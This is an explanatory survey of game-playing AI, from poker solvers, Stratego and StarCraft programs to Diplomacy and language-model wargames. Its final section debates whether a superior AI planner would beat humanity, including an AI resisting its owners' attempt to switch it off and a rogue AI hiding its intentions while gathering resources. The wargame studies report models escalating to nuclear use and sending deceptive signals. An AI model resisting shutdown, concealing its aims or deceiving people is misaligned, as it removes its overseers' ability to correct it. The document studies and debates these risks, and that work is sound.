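In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear on the table between rounds of betting. The simplest version that people play competitively is heads-up limit hold'em, which has two players, fixed bet sizes and a cap on the number of raises. In 2015, Bowling, Burch and colleagues announced in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved* that the game was "essentially weakly solved".

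The game has about 3 × 10^17 states, fewer than checkers, but it took eight years longer to solve. A checkers program can work out the value of a position once and store it. In the betting game, whether Ben should call depends on how often Ann bets with a jack, so his decision has no value of its own that a program could store. For the same reason, Bowling and colleagues say that Allis's "strongly solved" is not well defined for such games. Burch (2017) points out in *Time and Space* that both kinds of game are easy in the technical sense that the work grows only polynomially with the game's size, but that the difference in degree matters for very large games.

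The team used a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR, in which a program plays against itself and adjusts its strategy as follows:

1. Group together all states that look the same to the player who has to act, because they differ only in the opponent's hidden cards. Start with any probabilities for the actions in each group.
2. For each action, calculate how much better it would have done than the current mixture. This difference is the regret for not having chosen it. The calculation weights each state by how likely the cards and the opponent's play are to lead there, supposing that the player had tried to reach it, hence "counterfactual".
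3. Add the regrets to a running total for each action.
4. In the next round, choose each action in proportion to its total, and ignore actions whose total is negative.
5. Repeat many times, and take the average of all the strategies used.

For example, suppose a player chose rock and lost to paper, scoring −1. Paper would have scored one point more and scissors two points more, so in the next round the player chooses paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

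A player has low regret if no single fixed strategy would have done much better over all the rounds. The method works because when both players have low regret, no opponent can win much against either player's average strategy.

The hold'em computation used CFR+, a faster variant that resets negative regret totals to zero, so an action that has done badly can be played again as soon as it proves useful. The original proof for CFR+ had a gap, because the algorithm updates the two players in turn, which breaks the usual link between regret and exploitability. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (2018) gives a corrected version of the link. The poker result did not depend on that proof, because the team calculated the exploitability of the finished strategy directly.

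Computing that strategy took 200 computers 68.5 days. The strategy's exploitability is 0.986 mbb per hand, where an mbb is a thousandth of a big blind, the standard unit of stakes. By comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb per hand. The dealer's advantage is worth between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb per hand.

"Essentially solved" means that the strategy can be beaten, but by so little that a human lifetime of play would not reliably show it. An opponent who played the best response without error, 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, would play about 61 million hands and win some 60,000 big blinds on average. Luck would typically move that total by about 39,000 either way, so the opponent would finish ahead about 94% of the time, just short of the 95% limit that Bowling and colleagues set.

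The team named the program Cepheus and let the public play against it. Cepheus won 170 mbb per hand over more than 3.5 million hands. Among people who played at least 500 hands, the best fifth lost 87 mbb per hand, more than the 50 that professionals commonly aim to win from a weaker opponent. So equilibrium play profits from human mistakes without a model of its opponents.

How much it leaves on the table is clearer from matches against older programs, whose exploitability the team could calculate.

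| Program | Loss to a best response (mbb per hand) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb per hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |

Against the four opponents, Cepheus won only 4% to 10% of what a best response would have won. Hyperborean 2009 was by far the most exploitable of the four, yet it lost less to Cepheus than Polaris did. Davis (2015) cites extensive similar evidence that exploitability can be a poor predictor of results against actual opponents.

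### Libratus and Pluribus

In no-limit hold'em, players may bet any amount they have. The two-player version has more than 10^160 decision points, according to *Solving zero-sum extensive-form games with arbitrary payoff uncertainty models* (2019), so no program can run CFR on the whole game. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus to get around this. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals and won by 147 mbb per hand, about four standard deviations above zero.

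Libratus first computed a rough strategy for a simplified game that treated similar hands and similar bets as identical. During play, it re-solved the rest of each hand in more detail. Each night it added responses to bet sizes that the professionals had used often and its rough strategy handled poorly.

Solving the rest of a hand separately is risky, because the right play there depends on what the players would have done in other parts of the game. Brown and Sandholm's *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* handles this by requiring that the new strategy give the opponent no more than the rough strategy would have, whatever hand they hold. The opponent then gains nothing by steering towards the part that Libratus has solved again. A simpler version, which assumes that the opponent has followed the rough strategy so far, lacks this guarantee but did surprisingly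 well in most of the paper's tests.

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019, played six-player no-limit hold'em. It computed its rough strategy in eight days on one 64-core server. During play, it searched only a few moves ahead and assumed that each player would then continue in one of four ways, such as folding or raising more often. Over 10,000 hands against five professionals, it won 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25. That is much weaker evidence than Libratus's result, although Pluribus also won a second experiment, in which one professional at a time faced five copies of it.

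Nobody knows how exploitable these two programs are, because the games are too large to compute an exact best response. DeepStack, which beat professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em shortly before Libratus did, passed a partial test. Several earlier programs had lost over 3,000 mbb per hand to a simple exploiting method, about four times what they would have lost by folding every hand, but DeepStack beat that method.

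Later work has mostly reduced the computation needed for such play and made the methods more general. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) introduced variants of CFR, one of which outperformed CFR+ in every game tested. In 2020 the program ReBeL, which learned by self-play with far less poker-specific design, beat one of Libratus's former opponents by 165 mbb per hand over 7,500 hands. Researchers have also turned to other games with hidden information, such as Stratego.

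### Exploiting an opponent at limited risk

Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) write in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* that programs approximating an equilibrium "tend to only win slightly against weak opponents". A best response wins more if the model of the opponent is right.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, tested how much depends on that condition. They modelled seven limit hold'em programs, typically from five million observed hands each, and computed an approximate best response to each model. Each response beat its target, but most did badly against the other programs. A60, for example, was weak enough to lose 2,170 mbb per hand to the response aimed at it, yet it beat all six responses aimed at other programs.

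Their remedy is the restricted Nash response. Suppose the opponent follows the model for the whole hand with probability p and otherwise plays freely, and the player cannot tell which. Milec and colleagues describe this as a new game that begins with a chance move only the opponent sees. The restricted response is an equilibrium strategy for this new game. When p is 0, it is an equilibrium strategy for the original game, and when p is 1, it is a best response to the model. Johanson and colleagues prove that for any p above 0, no strategy with the same exploitability or less does better against the model.

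In the betting game, suppose Ann's model is that Ben always calls. If p is below 2/3, Ben can fold often enough when he plays freely to bring the overall rate of calls down to 2/3, so Ann keeps bluffing with a third of her jacks. If p is above 2/3, he cannot bring the rate that low, and she stops bluffing. She then wins half a chip per hand if Ben does always call, but nothing if he folds to every bet.

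In a large game, the many decisions can switch at different values of p, which makes the trade-off more gradual. The table gives some of the poker results in mbb per hand. Johanson and colleagues chose p so that each restricted response had an exploitability of about 100 mbb per hand. The averages cover the seven programs and a near-equilibrium program.

| Target | Best response, against target | Best response, average | Restricted response, against target | Restricted response, average | Near-equilibrium program, against target |
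|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 | 68 |

The restricted responses keep a good part of the gain and avoid the heavy losses. But their averages are close to the near-equilibrium program's 56, so they are worth using mainly when the player has some idea who the opponent is. A program can find that out during a match. One that chose among four restricted responses based on their results won more than the near-equilibrium program did, even against two programs it had no model of.

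A player can also decide in advance how much loss to accept. *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) calls a strategy ε-safe if it falls short of a safe value by at most ε. In rock-paper-scissors, a player willing to risk 0.1 points per round could play paper 43.3% of the time, rock 33.3% and scissors 23.3%. On average, this wins 0.2 points per round against someone who always plays rock, and loses 0.1 against someone who always plays paper or always plays scissors.

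Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, let a player risk only what the opponent has already given away in gifts. A gift is a move that loses something against an equilibrium strategy, like Ann's check with a king. The algorithms keep a running count of these gifts, as Jeary and Turrini (2023) explain in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*.

Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth option that loses a point to each of the other three. If the opponent picks it once, a player using the equilibrium strategy gains a point and can then risk it. The player could, for example, choose paper outright, expecting rock. If the opponent plays scissors instead, the player loses the point and returns to the equilibrium strategy. The player's average total never falls below zero, whatever the opponent does. Points are counted using the average result of the player's randomised strategy against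 the opponent's move, so a lucky win doesn't give the player more to risk.

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, so nobody can exploit an opponent who plays rock too often without risking the value of the game. Poker has gifts, but counting them usually requires an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure safety against the worst-case result of the player's approximate strategy, which gives a weaker but usable guarantee.

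*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes the most recent method, a program that checks each strategy before using it. The program starts with an equilibrium strategy and looks for actions that the opponent clearly takes too often or too rarely. It builds a cautious model of the opponent from these actions, computes restricted responses, and calculates the exact exploitability of each one. It plays a response only if its exploitability is within a set limit, so a bad model can reduce the program's winnings but cannot push its expected loss per hand above that limit.

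They tested it in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, against 24 scripted opponents. The method won 6.2 times as much as a program that waited for firm proof of a profitable weakness before departing from equilibrium. Another program used the same model but mixed a full best response into its play, and its exploitability was almost 14 times the budget. The exact check limits the method to small games. Even in a slightly larger version of Leduc, short matches often ended before the program had enough evidence to act.

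### Trembling hands

An equilibrium strategy can also gain less from an opponent's mistake than it safely could. Suppose an opponent makes a bet that is never sensible, and one reply would win 10 chips on average while another would win only 1. Either reply makes the bet a mistake, so a perfect opponent never makes it, and an equilibrium strategy can include either reply.

In 1975, the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a way to rule out the careless reply. He assumed that every player makes each available move with at least some tiny probability, as if their hands might tremble, and looked for an equilibrium under that condition. The strategies that these equilibria approach as the minimum probabilities shrink towards zero form a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium. If the foolish bet occurs once in a thousand hands, the better reply gains 0.009 chips per hand over the careless one.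 This advantage shrinks as the bet becomes rarer but never disappears, so only the better reply remains in the equilibrium.

The refinement doesn't help a player profit from an opponent who calls or bluffs at the wrong rate. Ann still bluffs with a third of her jacks, and still gains nothing if Ben always calls. When cards are hidden, the best reply to a foolish bet may also depend on whether players tend to make it with strong hands or weak ones. Selten's definition accepts a reply that is best for one pattern of trembles, even if real opponents err in a different pattern. Miltersen and Sørensen compute proper strategies, which narrow the choice of replies by assuming that more harmful mistakes are much rarer, but this is still an assumption about the opponent.

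Such equilibria are harder to compute than ordinary ones. The algorithms in Farina (2023) find them exactly in games with up to half a billion possible endings, far fewer than limit hold'em has.

### More players and shared interests

Von Neumann's guarantee applies to two players with opposed interests. With three players, it can fail even in a simple game. Each player shows heads or tails, and if one differs from the other two, that player gives each of them a point.

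If all three players toss their coins, everyone breaks even on average and no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two players show heads every time, even without agreeing to, a third who tosses a coin is the odd one out in half the rounds and loses a point per round on average. If the two secretly agree on a random side each round, the third player loses a point per round on average with any strategy.

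"Everyone shows heads" and "everyone shows tails" are also equilibria. If one player follows the first while the other two follow the second, that player loses two points every round, although all three are using equilibrium strategies. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does.

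Pluribus had no theoretical guarantee that it would at least break even, so its designers relied on its results against professionals, who were not allowed to collude. CFR is also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with more than two players.

Equilibrium play is not safe in two-player games either if the players' interests partly coincide. Suppose a shopkeeper and a customer both gain from a sale. In equilibrium the sale goes ahead, but the shopkeeper could foolishly refuse, so the customer cannot be sure of gaining anything. The shopkeeper's mistake leaves both worse off, whereas in a zero-sum game one player's loss is the other's gain. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini propose a compromise in which a player responds to a prediction of the other's behaviour only as far as confidence in the prediction and a chosen safety margin allow. The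 margin limits how much the player can lose if the prediction is wrong, but it cannot guarantee the equilibrium result.

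## How strong are programs at war-like games?

In two-player hold'em, an opponent holds one of 1,326 possible hands. In Stratego, a board game about two armies, the opponent's pieces can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways. Other war-like games hide the map, run in real time or let players form alliances.

By 2026, programs could beat the best people at Stratego. The best StarCraft II program ranked in the top 0.2% of players when it had to act at roughly human speed. The best program at Diplomacy with negotiation plays about as well as a good human player. Simulated crises usually have no agreed score, so studies of them record what language models do rather than how well they play.

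### Stratego: hidden pieces

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on one side of a 10 × 10 board, and the two then take turns moving one piece. A player can see where an enemy piece stands but not what it is. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players show their pieces, and the lower-ranking piece usually leaves the board. Whoever captures the enemy flag wins. Each player has about 1.4 × 10^33 ways to set up, if identical pieces are treated as interchangeable.

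Libratus's search covered every hand that its poker opponent could hold, but no search can cover Stratego's 10^33 arrangements. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built DeepMind's program DeepNash to play without searching. It learned only from games against itself.

Self-play can go round in circles when information is hidden. In Matching Pennies, a player who notices that the opponent favours heads will exploit it, the opponent will switch to tails, and so on. DeepNash's training method avoids this in three steps:

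1. Choose a reference strategy for each player, and charge players for moving away from it. If a player picks an action with probability π and the reference probability is π_ref, the charge is η log(π/π_ref), paid to the opponent. The constant η sets its size.
2. Let both players learn in this altered game until their strategies settle. The charge guarantees that they do.
3. Make the settled strategies the new references, and repeat.

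In an example from Perolat and colleagues, both players start with a reference strategy of 99.9% heads, and η = 0.2. In the first round, the player who wants the coins to match settles at 89.6% heads, and the other at 26.3%. The same equations give about 47% and 39% in the second round, and 48% and 50% in the third, close to the equilibrium in which both players choose heads half the time. In Stratego, a neural network only approximates these steps, so the proof that they lead to an equilibrium does not cover the finished program.

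In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and reached third place in the site's rankings. It also won more than 97% of its games against older programs.

DeepNash's human opponents may not have been very strong. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out that most serious players had left Gravon by then, and that the final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. The opponents also did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, so they are not neutral, but DeepNash's later record supports them. At the 2023 world championship it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including losses to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

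Their own program, Ataraxos, played 20 games in the summer of 2025 against Pim Niemeijer, a Dutch player with four world championships. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1, a score of 85%, which is equivalent to a lead of about 300 Elo points. Such margins are rare in Stratego because both sides have to randomise and take risks, so weaker players win more often than in chess.

The conditions helped Niemeijer somewhat. The games were spread over three weeks, he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and he earned an extra $100 for each win. Each player had 15 minutes, plus three free seconds per move. Ataraxos used about 1.3 seconds per move, so it did not need more thinking time than a person. At the world championship that August, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

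Ataraxos also learned from self-play alone, in 163 million games. Training took about a week on 16 data-centre graphics processors. The total cost, including the training of a further network, was less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that DeepNash's training would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million.

Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos searches before each move:

1. A network trained on self-play games guesses what the hidden pieces are, and Ataraxos draws many possible arrangements from these guesses.
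2. For each candidate move, it plays the game on for up to 40 half-moves from those arrangements, choosing both sides' moves itself.
3. It estimates how good the resulting positions are, and shifts its probabilities towards the moves that did well.
4. It picks its move at random according to the new probabilities.

The shift in step 3 has to be small. In tests against a fixed opponent, search raised Ataraxos's rating from 2095 to 2218. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty for moving away from the network's original choice, the rating fell to 1733, much lower than without search. In the playouts, the opponent moves as Ataraxos would, so an unrestrained search finds a strategy close to a best response to Ataraxos itself, and that strategy does badly against other opponents. The poker programs aimed at a single opponent failed for the same reason.

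Players noticed that Ataraxos punished mistakes well and that, when behind, it kept stalling and harassing in a way some people found rude. It also made some bluffs that people consider far too risky.

The match does not show how exploitable Ataraxos is. Niemeijer had 20 games to find a weakness, whereas KataGo's adversary trained for about a million games. He had more practice at Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side, where he lost a 50-game series 26 to 21 to a version without search. Even after those 50 games against a similar opponent, he lost a second series 31 to 14 when search was added.

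*Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026. In a university news article that day, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, Zewe (2026) suggests that such a system could someday help people plan military manoeuvres. That would need more than a strong Stratego program, since real commanders, unlike Stratego players, do not have a complete list of the enemy's forces.

### StarCraft II: a hidden map in real time

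In a real-time game, players do not take turns, so a program might win by acting faster instead of planning better. Generals.io, a simple online war game, largely rules this out by giving both players the same number of moves. Armies grow on a mostly hidden grid, and a player wins by capturing the enemy general.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for this game in seven days on four graphics processors. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings of a two-month trial on the public ladder. It beat one of the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18, equivalent to leads of about 180 and 100 Elo points.

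StarCraft II is much more complex. Players gather resources, build bases, choose which of many kinds of unit to produce, and command hundreds of them at once. They see only what their own units see. A game lasts around ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, with roughly 10^26 possible choices at each step.

DeepMind's AlphaStar first played professionals in a demonstration in January 2019. Smithsonian Magazine reports that it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz five times in a row, but that a later version lost to him in public. According to Fortune (2019), human players thought the program had unfair advantages. For example, it did not have to move a camera around the map, as a person must.

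DeepMind then required the final version of the program to use a camera and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds, including camera movements (*AlphaStar*, 2019). A professional player approved these limits. They make the program's speed comparable to a person's, though a program may still waste fewer of its actions.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe the training. AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from recorded games, which already made it better than 84% of ranked players. It then trained for 44 days in a "league" with three kinds of program:

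- **Main agents** tried to beat everyone, and played most often against the opponents that gave them trouble.
- **Main exploiters** played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- **League exploiters** looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

The exploiters look for weaknesses, as KataGo's adversary did, but they do so while the main agent is still training. In a smaller experiment, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

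Recorded human games mattered even more. A version of AlphaStar trained without them was rated only 149 in the same kind of test, while StarCraft II's weakest built-in opponent was rated 418. A beginner who tries a new strategy in StarCraft nearly always carries it out badly and loses, so a program that learns only from wins is unlikely to keep using it. Learning from human games first gave AlphaStar many strategies that it could already carry out.

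The final version of AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's official servers. It was rated above 99.8% of ranked players with each of StarCraft's three races, the armies that players can choose. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* puts it in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 players in Europe, so up to about 135 people there could have been as good or better. AlphaStar was extremely strong, but this result does not show that it was superhuman.

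AlphaStar could also have done worse in a long match. Vinyals and colleagues note that anonymous games do not measure how well opponents could exploit it if they played it repeatedly. Komincz said he could still spot some weaknesses in the final version.

AlphaStar's result is seven years old, and later work has mostly had other aims. *TacticCraft* (2025) lists two successors from Chinese companies, Tencent's TStarBot and SenseTime's DI-Star, and adapts DI-Star to follow tactical instructions in plain language. Nobody appears to have published a better result against top human players under comparable limits.

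Many recent programs use a general language model to plan. Their usual test is StarCraft II's built-in computer opponent, which has ten difficulty levels. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) lists them, starting with "Very Easy". The computer cheats at the top three, so level 7, "Elite", is the highest at which it plays fairly.

In *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025), a small language model with extra training won 19 of 20 games at level 6. *JEV-Star* (2026) uses GPT-6 to make plans and a fast controller to carry them out. This system won both its games at level 7, after building up an economy and launching its first attacks at around seven to eight minutes. The controller alone did not win within the 20-minute limit.

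Two games are too few to estimate a win rate, and level 7 is far below AlphaStar. In tests by Vinyals and colleagues, the built-in Elite opponent was rated 603, while even a reduced AlphaStar was rated 1,540. By the Elo formula, the Elite opponent would score about 0.5% against it. Still, these language models' progress from level 5 to level 7 in about two years is notable because they had no long training in StarCraft.

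### Diplomacy: alliances and talk

Diplomacy has simpler combat than StarCraft but is much harder socially. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then all reveal their orders at the same time, and the rules do not enforce any promises they made. There are no dice and all armies are equally strong, so a player usually needs another player's help to advance.

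In a game with seven players, even an equilibrium strategy does not guarantee any particular result. A program that learned only by playing copies of itself might also develop habits that human players do not share, and so fail to find allies among them.

Meta's program Cicero, published in 2022, was trained on about 125,000 games that people had played online, some 40,000 of them with messages. It worked as follows:

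1. It predicted every player's next moves from the board and the conversation so far.
2. It looked for orders that would do well against those predictions, with a penalty for moves that people would be unlikely to make.
3. A language model wrote messages that fitted the orders it planned for itself and hoped for from others.
4. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical or would give too much away.

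Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league with five-minute turns. The players were not told during the games that one of them was a program. Cicero averaged a score of 25.8%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. An equal share among seven players would be 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026) notes that Meta itself described this as human-level play. Few of the world's best players took part, and short turns limit how much a person can negotiate.

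The score also does not show how much of Cicero's success came from talking and how much from planning. Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to separate the two in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), using about two dozen further games between Cicero and people. Cicero usually outplayed them, but it was poor at persuasion and deception, so most of its advantage came from its choice of moves. This fits the results for Diplomacy without messages, where another Meta program, Diplodocus, took first place in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players.

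General language models can now play the full game of Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a mid-sized open model, with three rounds of negotiation per turn. Larger models did better on average. But 6% to 14% of the models' orders were invalid, an error that experienced human players rarely make.

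OpenAI's o3 outscored the Chinese model Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points on the benchmark's scale when messages were forbidden, but by only 0.65 when the models could negotiate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One possible explanation is that o3 acted as if it were bound by its agreements. Twenty games against a weak fixed opponent are not enough to tell whether this is right, and they don't show how either model would do against people. In 2026, Clubic still counted Diplomacy among the games that programs had not clearly mastered.

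### Professional wargames and simulated crises

In a professional wargame, officers, officials or other experts play the leaders of countries in an invented crisis. They can usually propose any action that seems realistic, and umpires decide what happens next. The organisers want to learn how people might decide, so there is often no winner, and without one a program can't have a rating.

Researchers have instead put language models in the leaders' roles and recorded how far they escalate. Most later studies build on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. In it, eight copies of one language model each ran a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Every day, they chose from 27 actions, from sending messages to a full nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. Each simulation began with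 an invasion, a cyberattack or no particular conflict.

Rivera and colleagues gave each kind of action a score and tracked the totals:

| Kind of action | Escalation score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Keeping the status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

All five models in the study escalated, even when the simulation began without a conflict. They tended to build up arms and sometimes escalated suddenly. Nuclear strikes were rare, and the most extreme behaviour came from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions safely. The escalation scores depend on a judgement about how much worse one action is than another. For example, five non-violent escalations count as much as one nuclear strike.

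The study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have escalated less. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison by giving the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to language models and to 214 national security experts, who played in teams. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and the individual actions they chose differed significantly from the experts'. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. When the models first simulated a discussion among the players, it was shallow and unnaturally harmonious.

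Newer models still escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders of nuclear-armed states. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying, and none gave in or withdrew, even when losing badly. They also sent deceptive signals about their intentions and reasoned about their opponents' beliefs.

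These tendencies depend a good deal on the instructions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) added two simple, non-technical measures to the design of an earlier wargame study and substantially reduced escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests whether the language of the prompt also matters. Nine models played a country in a dispute over an invented resource, choosing a level of pressure from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). Only the language differed up to the decision the researchers compared. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of test from escalation to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

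Whether a model takes part can also depend on how the researchers describe the task. Several of the nine models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same choice as a move in an academic game. A model's moves in such a game are therefore uncertain evidence of what it would advise in a real crisis.

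### Why escalation is not a measure of skill

In the game with the invented resource, only the model's country has nuclear weapons, and a launch destroys the opponent and wins the game. The model has to arm the weapons publicly first, but launching has no other downside. Under the rules, launching is the best move, and a model that holds back is playing badly. Most people would judge that restraint to be good behaviour, because they consider values that the rules leave out.

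A high escalation score could come from a poor strategist who misreads every threat, or from a good one whose instructions reward conquest. Researchers would need an agreed goal and many games against capable opponents to tell the two apart. Payne's simulation produced winners, but they beat only other language models. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people, but the two groups played separately, so the results show how their decisions differed but not who would have won.

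### What each game leaves out

The table compares the games by how much of war they include. Each row also shows how much practice the program had.

| Game | Hidden from a player | Opponents | What decides the result | Practice behind the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Types of the enemy pieces | One | Capturing the flag | 163 million games against itself |
| Generals.io | Most of the map | One | Capturing the enemy general | Seven days of self-play |
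| StarCraft II | Most of the map | One | Destroying the enemy's buildings | Human games, then 44 days in the league |
| Diplomacy | Other players' plans | Six | Number of supply centres held | About 125,000 human games, and self-play |
| Crisis simulation | Other leaders' plans | One or more | The researchers' scale, if any | Usually none |

The first four games have fixed rules. A Stratego player doesn't know where the enemy's strongest piece is, but knows that there is exactly one and which pieces it can defeat. A StarCraft scout may find an unexpected army, but never a type of unit that isn't in the game. Diplomacy players can break their promises, but they can't invent a new weapon, bring in an eighth country or refuse to accept the result. The umpires of a professional wargame can allow some of these surprises.

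The rules of these games also define winning in advance. AlphaStar and Ataraxos could learn from wins and losses because every game ended with a clear result. Leaders in a real or simulated crisis may disagree about whether a ceasefire counts as a success, and they may change their minds as the damage grows.

Above all, these programs could practise in simulation. Sokota and colleagues limit their claims to problems for which somebody can build a "fast, accurate" simulator. Their simulator was designed to process about 10 million Stratego moves per second, and the rules of Stratego are short enough to program exactly. A wargame with 214 experts produces a few dozen records of teams' decisions, and the umpires may misjudge what would really have happened.

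## Would a superior planner win a real conflict?

Some people who worry about advanced AI argue that humans would lose a real conflict with an AI system much better at planning, just as an amateur loses to a chess program. Odds games test part of this argument, but the rest depends on how a real conflict differs from a game.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The best-known defenders of the argument are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A summary of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) claims that superintelligent AI would crush humanity as easily as modern programs crush the best human chess players. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's website, explains that Yudkowsky and Soares could not predict Stockfish 17's moves but could easily predict that it would beat them. They think that as AI acting in the real world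 gets smarter, it will likewise become harder to predict what it does but easier to predict that it will achieve its goals.

Predicting who will win a game takes different evidence from predicting the moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves, so a weaker player can't know that. Predicting the winner only requires knowing how strong the two players are.

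Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, is blunter. titotal quotes him as saying that the details of such a fight don't matter, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". Miles explains in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), why superhuman game programs have not been dangerous. He is certain to lose to AlphaGo, but he loses only a game of Go. If a program like that misbehaves, its owners can switch it off and change it. A general system that acts in the world as a whole could treat their attempt to switch it off as an opponent's move and plan against it.

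Yudkowsky's *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) is a parable about people who doubt that anyone could be so superior. Mr. Humman, a small-town chess player, gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting International Master. He loses badly, and insists that no single number can describe a player's strength because everyone is better at some things and worse at others. Tessa, a young woman, asks him to imagine comparing two players' likely moves in every possible position. If one player's moves are better in 90% of positions, a single number predicts the results well. She adds that other masters might be able to exploit the visitor's weaknesses, but Humman can't even see them. Humman then uses the same arguments to dismiss superintelligence, and the story ends with mosquito-sized robots killing him and Tessa.

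Several readers found Humman a caricature, but Tessa's point about chess is sound. Some Go programs can be exploited, but KataGo's weakness was so hard to find that even these programs partly support her point.

People are confident that Stockfish will beat an amateur because engines have played a huge number of games against people and other programs. Nobody has such a record for conflicts between people and superhuman planners. The forecast that the planner would win therefore relies on the comparison with chess, but ordinary chess games start with equal armies.

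### Would people have an extra queen?

titotal objects that an amateur can beat Stockfish with an extra queen. If people discovered a rogue AI (one acting against their wishes) early enough, it might be far more intelligent than they are but have far fewer resources. Miles's reasoning would also imply that Stockfish obviously beats an amateur at queen odds, but titotal nearly always won. titotal concludes that some imbalance of resources will defeat any level of intelligence. A less intelligent AI that people can control might then help them defeat a more intelligent one.

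One reply is that Stockfish was the wrong program to test, because it does not try to exploit weaker players. Leela does, and only players far stronger than titotal break even with it at queen odds in blitz. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* recommends that anyone who believes structural advantages usually outweigh intelligence play Leela.

The reply changes how large an advantage is needed to beat a more skilled player, but it doesn't show that skill can overcome any disadvantage. A near-beginner beat Leela when the engine started without its bishops and knights. At the extreme, a player with only a king can't win, however well they plan, because a lone king can't give checkmate.

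Another reply draws on strategy video games, where the computer often gets extra resources at the higher difficulty levels. A commenter on titotal's post points out that people reliably beat it anyway. This fits the odds results, in which an extra piece was worth less to a weaker player. It would be a bad sign for humanity if people used their armies and factories as clumsily as those programs use their extra resources.

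A chess game also starts at a fixed time, and both players know they are playing. A rogue AI could hide its intentions while it gained resources, and another commenter argues that it would not let people discover the conflict until it was sure of winning. titotal's scenario assumes people find out early, but detecting deception is itself a contest of intelligence.

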